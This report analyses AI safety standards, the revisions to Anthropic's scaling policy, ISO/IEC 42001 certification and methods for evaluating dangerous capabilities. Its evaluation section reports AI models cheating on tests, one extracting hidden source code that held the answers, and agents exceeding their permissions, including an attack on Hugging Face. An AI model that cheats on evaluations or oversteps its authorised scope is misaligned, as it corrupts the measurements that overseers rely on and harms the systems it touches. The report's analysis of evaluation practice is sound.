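A firm at level 5 or 6 that helps to write the standard can thus easily make itself look good by arguing for the lower line. The line can end up low even if nobody acts in bad faith, because drafters look for measures that experts agree are feasible, and the best evidence that a measure is feasible is that several companies already take it. The resulting text will tend to stay close to common practice, and most signatories will meet most of it on the first day.

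A standard of 5 could still improve safety practice. If the firm at level 3 improved to meet it, all five firms would comply and the average would rise to 6.4. The improvement would also come from the firm with the weakest practice. A standard of 7 might achieve less, since the firm at level 3 could decide it was out of reach and refuse to sign.

Writing the practice into a public rule also lets outsiders hold a firm to it, because a firm whose practice later falls below the rule has broken it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about company policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If a company states how much risk it will tolerate, others can see when it weakens its standards. They found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

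But checking compliance detects a retreat only when a firm falls below the standard. After the weakest firm has risen to 5, the firm at 9 could fall to 5. All five would still comply, so the adherence rate would stay at 100 per cent, but the average would drop to 5.6, lower than before the standard existed. To judge whether a standard has helped, an outsider needs to know where each firm started and where it is now. Nobody has measurements this simple for AI developers.

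A law can also penalize companies for breaking their promises without dictating what they must promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues report, allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. Fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them or word them loosely.

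### When the author rewrites its own rule

Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times before 2026. In version 2.0, of October 2024, early signs of self-replication no longer triggered the level 3 safeguards automatically and led only to more testing and faster preparation. The company also extended the maximum time between rounds of tests from three months to six. But it kept its main promise, and version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

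Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now recommends stronger security, meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model, but doesn't promise to follow that recommendation alone.

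The company retained some conditional promises to delay. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. It also added a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

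The change is clearest in how Anthropic treats its competitors' behaviour. In a 2023 footnote, the company said it would not count other developers' models when judging its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to go ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk others already create, provided it has approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The Forum's June 2025 report had warned that such comparisons could lead to "risk creep", in which each developer adds only a little to the existing risk but the total keeps growing.

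Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds were harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the higher levels of protection, since the research organisation RAND considers its own strictest security level "currently not possible".

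Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer paused while its competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

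Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, give a mixed assessment of the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, but they do not expect the same reaction to a report in which the company admits the risk is too high and justifies the release. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without adding comparable reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

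Their view became more favourable as they studied the new version. They point out that the promise to pause always had an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever keep that promise. The existing protections stayed in place, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it won't follow.

Another argument they report for the change is that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean a costly pause. This is a real problem, but it is equally an argument against letting the company judge its own models. An outside judge would remove the temptation and leave the promise intact. Anthropic itself writes in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate. The argument about competition has a similar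 weakness, because it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers who would overtake it, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

The new policy is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic agreed to at Seoul. The Seoul text allows a company's approach to evolve if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. But the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do.

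Anthropic's board can vote to change the company's own policy but not the EU code. The company now addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so removing the promise from its policy did not remove its obligations as a signatory. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times, none of which changed the code. Anthropic must still decide whether the risks of each model the code covers are acceptable before it proceeds, but it writes the criteria for that decision itself.

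## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate checks inside a company

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must instead satisfy an outside auditor that it meets a standard it cannot change on its own. The standard, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. An article for the think tank CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis) lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as certificate holders.

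### From scope to certificate

The company first sets the scope, meaning the part of its organisation and the products and activities that the management system covers. The auditor checks only what falls within that scope. AWS reminds customers seeking their own certificate that they are responsible for defining its scope. A company can also run several management systems. Oracle, a business-software company, has certificates for five, including one for its cloud AI services and another for its health services. Starting with one product is a sensible way to learn the standard, but someone who hears only that a company "has ISO 42001" cannot tell how much of the company an auditor has examined.

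Within the scope, the company assesses its risks and decides how much risk it will accept. An annex to the standard lists sources of risk specific to AI, such as model drift, in which a model's performance worsens as conditions change. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the company must also do an impact assessment when a system could strongly affect individuals, groups or society. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to do one.

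Next it chooses controls, which are specific measures for dealing with those risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them in nine areas, which 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from a seller of AI voice agents, sets out:

- AI policies
- internal organisation
- resources such as data and tools
- impact assessment
- the life cycle of AI systems
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
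- relationships with third parties and customers

The company compares its own measures with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or leaving out each control. For example, a firm that only buys AI tools could leave out controls on development. The controls are general. One requires the company to define and document how it will verify that its AI systems work, but does not name the tests or set a pass mark. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

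The company then runs the system for a while, audits itself and has its senior managers review the results. After that, the outside certifier examines the system in two stages. In the first, the auditor mainly reads documents, including the scope, the risk assessments, the statement of applicability and the internal audit report, and judges whether the company is ready for the second stage. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and reads records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company has to correct any unmet requirement, which auditors call a non-conformity, and the certifier won't issue a certificate until the company has dealt with the serious ones.

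A certificate usually lasts three years. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page describes the usual cycle of a shorter surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A developer can release several models between audits, and the auditor does not have to examine any of them before release.

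Brindle, the hypothetical developer, requires a risk review before release, but its team filled in the review form a week after releasing an update. An auditor who compared the two dates would record a non-conformity. But the auditor would probably not discover that Brindle's assistant answers dangerous questions in another language, because the records would show that staff had carried out all the tests they planned. Certification can therefore bring a company's practice closer to its policy without revealing that the practice fails to make the product safe.

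### The auditor's sample, rules and fee

Auditors cannot read every record, so they take samples. Suppose Brindle made 200 updates in a year and skipped the review for 10 of them. An auditor who picks 10 updates at random has about a 59 per cent chance of missing all the unreviewed ones. With a sample of 30, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. A clean audit is therefore better evidence against widespread neglect than against occasional lapses. The occasional lapses may be the ones that matter, for instance if staff skip the review only when a competitor is about to launch.

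The company chooses its certifier and pays for the audit, so a certifier that often fails its clients may lose them to a more lenient one. The main protection is a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from selling management-system consultancy and requires them to manage other threats to their impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, also requires bodies that certify AI management systems to use auditors who understand AI and to allow enough time for the audit, but it does not require them to test the company's models.

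National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow such rules, and can withdraw accreditation from those that don't. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited the audit firm Schellman in 2024. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who work there, describe it as the first firm ANAB accredited for this standard. The UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for the standard, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. AWS and Google Cloud obtained their certificates in late 2024, before ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42006.

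Schellman has certified Anthropic, AWS, IBM and Oracle. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report that IBM's certification took less than three months and produced no non-conformities. Their article, which IBM published to promote its models, quotes Schellman's chief executive as proud to be IBM's partner and describes a "trusted, long-term relationship" between the firms. IBM may have been well prepared, and none of this shows that the audit was lenient. But a clean result could also come from a narrow scope or a small sample, and an outsider would need the audit report to know which explanation is right. Microsoft makes the audit report on its Microsoft 365 products available with the certificate on its Service Trust Portal.

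### Reading a certificate

The audit firm A-LIGN issued a typical ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Automation Anywhere, a company that sells software for automating office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) gives a certification date of 21 October 2025 and an expiry date three years later. It also refers to version 1.2 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025. That statement gives the reasons for leaving out any controls, and the reference lets a careful customer know that it exists and how old it is.

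A-LIGN's certificate covers only the management system "as defined by the scope". A-LIGN writes that it "shall in no way imply" that Automation Anywhere's products, processes or services are certified, and this applies even to products within the scope. The company may not put the certification mark on its products.

Another certifier, EY CertifyPoint, uses similar terms in a Google certificate for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard (*Certificate*, 2026). It cites the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" and gives no assurance about the certified organisation's performance. It adds that the certificate gives no immunity from legal obligations.

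Companies tend to describe their certificates as covering more than they do. Google Cloud writes that its Cloud Platform, Workspace and Gemini app "are certified" as compliant with ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft claims its certificate demonstrates that two of its AI products "are validated by an independent third party", but the auditor assessed how Microsoft manages those products. A buyer could easily take either statement to mean that someone had tested the products.

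### What the AI developers' certificates cover

Public descriptions of the certificate's scope vary in detail. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 without naming any products. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about commercial products, among the credentials for Claude for Work and the API through which other firms build on its models. The *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), in a public register run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, records the certificate but gives no scope.

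The most direct evidence on model training comes from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates cover model development as well as products. Consistent with this, OpenAI says on its *Security & privacy* page that its management system covers its consumer and business products and models in its role as an "AI producer and AI provider". In ISO's vocabulary, a producer designs and develops AI systems, and a provider supplies them.

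| Company | What the company says is covered | Certifier it names | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; listed with its commercial products | Schellman | Included, according to Bodkin and colleagues |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Mastermind, for the first two | Not stated |
| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models | Schellman | Probably included |
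| Google | Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | None on its product page | Not stated |
| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | None | Included, according to Bodkin and colleagues |

The distinction between a model and a service matters most for cloud companies. Amazon's Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, so a certificate for how Amazon runs Bedrock is little evidence of how other companies trained their models. The scope of Microsoft's certificate likewise includes models that OpenAI trained and Microsoft offers through Azure. The list of covered services can also change, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers readers to the certificate for the current list.

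None of the six scope descriptions mentions testing for dangerous capabilities. A company whose scope includes model development could put such tests in its management system. The auditor would then check that staff followed the company's procedures for running the tests and acting on the results. But the standard doesn't require a company to test for any particular capability. Two certified firms also present their testing as separate from certification. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists certifications and pre-deployment testing separately, and Gauthier and Leist describe the stress tests on IBM's Granite models as going "beyond certification requirements".

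The companies don't say whether their certificates cover their own use of AI either. They could include it, since one of the nine areas in Annex A concerns the use of AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues point out that developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public. It is unclear whether OpenAI's phrase "consumer and business AI products and models" covers a model that only its own researchers use.

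### Whether OpenAI holds a certificate

CEPA's list includes OpenAI, but some of its own pages appear to contradict this. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO certifications on security and privacy but does not mention ISO/IEC 42001.

The table is weak evidence against a certificate, because it covers only six programmes on security, privacy and government use. It also omits two of the ISO standards named on the Trust Portal and the payment-card standard that OpenAI says it meets for parts of ChatGPT. The *Security & privacy* page displays a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified". Beside the badge, OpenAI says only that it maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, which a company can do without having the system certified. It uses the word "certifications" for the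 main security standard. But Bodkin and colleagues also say that OpenAI is certified, and they describe the certification as accredited.

Dates may explain some of the disagreement. Of two unofficial websites that track companies' credentials, Efros (2026) found no such certificate for OpenAI as of May 2026, while stackposture's *OpenAI* (2026) page recorded one on 10 June. Neither is a strong source, but together they suggest that OpenAI announced its certificate around that time and did not update all its pages. OpenAI most likely holds one, but its security page does not name the certifier or give the date of issue, so a customer would need to see the certificate itself to confirm this.

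### Which certified firms helped to write the standard

Oracle and Microsoft are the two certified companies publicly known to have worked on ISO/IEC 42001. Oracle says the standard was developed with its "active participation" but does not describe what it did. A Microsoft employee edited the text, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of the European committee.

Public information doesn't show whether the other five companies worked on this standard. Some of them had people on national AI committees in late 2024, but ISO and IEC had published the standard a year earlier.

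Both known contributors have had at least part of their business certified, but so have companies with no known part in the drafting, and two firms are too few for a comparison. Certification also doesn't show whether either firm changed what it did. Microsoft presents its certificate as assurance that it develops and operates the two products in line with its internal Responsible AI Standard. If a company helps write a standard that resembles its existing policy, it can pass the audit with little change. To tell whether this happened at Microsoft, an outsider would need to compare the company's practice before and after certification, or at least see which clauses its editor proposed.

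### Why the certificate does not satisfy the AI Act

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the AI Act's Article 17 requirement for a quality management system. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it had found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in what their management systems are for, and had ruled the standard unsuitable.

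Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 500 qualified applicants a year. The company that sells it expects two of them to win €20,000 each in compensation, so the fault would cost it €40,000, while a repair would cost €100,000. If risk means risk to the organisation, the company could decide not to repair the tool. Under the Act, the risk is the harm to the 500 applicants, whether or not any of them sues. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 should record what happens to these applicants, but the standard lets the company decide how much weight to give that record against its other objectives.

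A management system under ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation govern its AI in line with its own policies and objectives, whereas the system required by Article 17 of the EU AI Act exists to make sure that each high-risk product complies with the law. A company could therefore run an ISO/IEC 42001 system well and still sell a product that breaks the Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance, because the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems.

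CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the European standard meant to fill this gap, in July 2026. According to CEPA, its legal effect depends on formal recognition by the Commission, which gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, using ISO/IEC 42001 as a credential with customers worldwide and EN 18286 for its legal effect. Large companies can absorb the cost, but small ones may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

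### What a certificate is evidence of

A valid certificate is evidence that, within its scope, the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assessed them, chosen controls and kept records, and that an outside auditor has sampled the results and found that they meet the standard. This evidence is limited, but it is better than a company's unsupported statement that it takes safety seriously. The yearly audits make it harder for a company to write a policy for the first audit and then forget about it.

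The certificate doesn't show that the company judged its risks well, that its tests would find a dangerous fault or that its products are safe. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI that controls physical machines, also distinguishes assessing an organisation's management system from evaluating the AI system itself. It proposes leaving the auditor's finding as it is and adding a separate technical assessment of the AI system.

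A company can have a code review process that does not achieve its purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI now writes at least three-quarters of their new code. A company may require a person to approve each change, and an auditor can confirm that the approvals are on file, but that person may have approved thousands of lines without understanding them. Bodkin and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 does not address how well staff understand the work. They propose that independent auditors take a sample of the work and question the people responsible for it, who would answer without AI help.

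Defenders of the standard argue that safety requires a disciplined process. If nobody at a company knows who can stop a release, a test that reveals a danger may change nothing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) shows how a management system could help with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company writes the scope and procedures of the attacks into its operating rules, has managers review the results and records how staff corrected each fault. Testing organised this way can continue through staff changes and new products, and an auditor can check that it does. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given his firm a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy.

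This is a good reason to want developers to have such systems, and to worry about one that couldn't pass the audit. It is a weaker reason to trust a developer that has passed, because unsafe companies can meet a precondition too. The effect of certification on results is easier to study in older industries, where researchers can compare accident records. Certification can't yet help a customer choose among AI developers, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all hold certificates.

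An audit comparing them would need to examine more than the management system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside experts to evaluate developers' systems and practices and verify their safety claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such an auditor could ask Brindle for access to the assistant and ask it the dangerous questions in another language.

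## How internal model evaluations relate to external standards

AI developers do most of the testing of their models themselves and describe it in a system card, a report they publish with a new model. Auditors who certify a company's management system do not test its models. A test for a dangerous capability, which developers call an evaluation, has seven steps. The developer works out how someone could cause harm with the model, chooses tasks that stand in for that harm, tries to get the model to perform at its best and scores the attempts. It then compares the score with a threshold, decides whether to release the model and reports the result. Public agencies, standards bodies and the drafters of the EU code have written guidance on these steps, but they leave the developer many of the choices that determine the result.

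### The external texts and their status

The safety chapter of the EU code of practice is the only one of these texts tied to a law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the law's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting access to a model or recalling it.

Under the code, an evaluation must give an accurate result for the test itself (internal validity), be a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test (external validity) and give consistent results when others repeat it (reproducibility). Samwald and colleagues give "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of internal validity but do not say how large. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the drafters told readers not to expect key performance indicators, which companies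 use to measure progress towards a goal, in the final version, and wrote that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its draft on testing language models, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can score. The agency asked for comments by 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft.

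ISO and IEC are developing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies existing software-testing standards to AI and ties the choice of tests to the system's risks (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 3, on verification and validation, is still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO/IEC registered part 7, on red-teaming, as a project in April 2025, and they list part 8, on systems that generate text, as a working-group draft. Singapore proposed part 8, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. These documents cover AI systems in general, so a developer who uses them still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous.

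### Choosing the danger and the tasks

Suppose staff at Brindle, the hypothetical developer, worry that a criminal with no technical training could use their next model to break into a small company's network. This scenario is their threat model, a description of who might do what harm and how. The code requires such scenarios for at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The number of scenarios and their detail need only be "appropriate", so Brindle could write one scenario about cyberattacks or thirty. If it overlooks criminals who already have some skill, it probably won't test how much the model adds to their abilities.

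Developers also add scenarios after something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, the company built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

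Brindle can't test its model by letting it attack a real company, so it needs substitutes. It could quiz the model on network security, build practice networks for it to attack, or compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only a search engine. The International Network advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and to explain why their tasks measure it. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to choose tasks that are easy for a machine to mark. A quiz, for example, is cheap and quick to mark, but a model that passes it may still be unable to break into a network.

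The practice networks and the study of novices would provide more direct evidence. But the International Network's guidance doesn't cover agent tests, studies of human novices or tests of safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for several of them. One document it recommends, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), includes suggestions for studies of how much a model helps people. The code lists such studies among its examples of acceptable methods but doesn't say which risks need them. The code also requires some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour they did not predict.

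### Getting the model to do its best

A model can fail a test it is able to pass because the prompt was badly worded, it had too little computing time or it was trained to refuse. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, tools and settings, a practice called elicitation. The code requires elicitation to be at least "state-of-the-art", to match what criminals who might misuse the model could manage themselves, and to use the tools the model will have in real products.

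The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers reported about their 2025 models. Anthropic, for example, reported varying the amount of computing available to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its cyber tests. It also reported some results from its weapons-related tests as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 20 per cent of single attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The higher figure is the relevant one for a hacker, who can see at once whether an attack worked, but it would overstate the danger from someone who can't tell which of five weapon recipes is correct.

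Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what they should receive under the code, including the model's chains of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI gave METR similar access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw chains of thought, a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, the software that passes tasks to a model, connects it to tools and manages its memory (METR, 2026).

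An evaluator can also tailor its prompts too closely to the test tasks. If Brindle rewrites its prompts until the model does well on 100 tasks, the score will overstate how well the model does on others. The International Network suggests exploring with two to five tasks, refining the prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the set, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final test.

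None of this establishes when an evaluator has tried hard enough. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That would let Brindle plan its tests, but it wouldn't show that another month of testing would find nothing new. The International Network tells evaluators to record every setting they tried but doesn't set a minimum level of effort.

### How many trials count as rigorous

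Suppose Brindle's model makes 50 independent attempts to break into a practice network and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 5.8 per cent, so Brindle can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is no higher than 5.8 per cent. After 300 failures in a row, that limit would be 1.0 per cent.

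Brindle could describe either test as rigorous, but they offer very different protection. If the model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 50 trials will fail and the test will miss the risk, compared with 0.2 per cent for 300 trials. Even the lower bound may not be reassuring, because a criminal who can make 100 attempts with a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

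Readers also need the number of runs to interpret OpenAI's result for Astra. For example, a rate of zero in 50 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the real danger. Thirty attempts at each of ten practice networks make 300 trials, but they provide less evidence about other networks than one attempt at each of 300 networks would. A second NIST document, NIST AI 800-3, proposes statistical models for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST tested these methods on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases they estimated uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

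The code mentions sample size and statistical power, meaning a test's chance of detecting a real effect, only as ways a company may demonstrate validity. The International Network recommends calculating the number of tasks needed, but balances this against cost. Its suggested division of tasks can easily leave a test too small. If Brindle has 100 tasks and keeps 20 for the final test, one failed attempt at each leaves an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the success rate. The International Network warns that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

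### How scoring rules change the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

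METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but this was very uncertain because METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most.

An invented example shows why the estimates came out in this order. A model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts (four out of six) and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of these tasks, whether the promise applied would depend on the scoring rule.

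Each rule for scoring cheating has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those attempts assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, but it may cheat mostly on the ones it can't solve. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a hole in the test software is itself a worrying skill if the threat is a cyberattack. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

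The harness can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that test learning and planning rather than any particular danger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same model's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward through a game, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. In the Provider Adapter harness, it could keep its earlier reasoning and use OpenAI's method for condensing long conversations, and its best score was 99.9 per cent.

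| Test | Scoring rule or harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Evaluator discards cheating attempts | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

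The difference did not come from longer reasoning. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off. The highest-scoring runs also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Standard harness lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness shows what one model can do with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's Standard harness score of 62.7 per cent.

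External guidance offers some help in choosing between harnesses. The International Network recommends judging every model's answers by the same criteria, but lets evaluators adapt prompts and settings to each model to find out the most it can do. For dangerous capabilities, the code similarly requires testing with tools equivalent to those in the expected product. A criminal who buys access to a model can also use the developer's features, so a score from a deliberately plain harness could badly understate the danger.

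External standards give less guidance on cheating. The International Network suggests cutting off internet access, isolating the test environment and using another AI model to scan the records for cheating, with people checking a sample of its findings. It does not say how to score the cheating that evaluators find. The code calls for companies to report how they scored their evaluations but lets them choose the scoring rule.

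### From a score to a published report

The next step is to decide whether the score indicates a dangerous model. Under the code, a company must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, but the code doesn't specify how large. The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe how to use thresholds but leave each company to set its own. The International Network excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance.

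After rejecting its own three numbers, METR had to use judgement, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on evidence from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging.

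The code does not require a company to bring in outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A test harness that lowers the new model's scores could therefore help it qualify. The code requires a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors but does not specify the harness.

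A company that decides to release a model must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision in detail and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The AI Office may therefore see the full evidence only after the public has started using the model.

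The report must explain how the company ran and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and how the results compare with human performance where that applies. It must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheats in 10 per cent of runs, five random samples have a 59 per cent chance of containing no cheating. The AI Office can ask for more, but it might have no reason to if the samples it receives show no cheating.

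The public may see much less. A company has to publish only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove details for security or commercial reasons. Outside evaluators can fill in some of what is missing, but developers can restrict what they publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. When outsiders test a model after its release, the code normally lets the company delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. It sets no such limit for tests before release, and says only that evaluators should control publication as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

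### Who influences whom

Companies' methods have entered the code in two ways. First, some provisions closely resemble older company policies. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy has counterparts to the code's safety margin and its "trigger points" for testing, which a company can define by computing power. Second, the code's glossary defines "best practice" as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so best practice changes if those companies change their minds about how to test. The code limits this effect by requiring many measures to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

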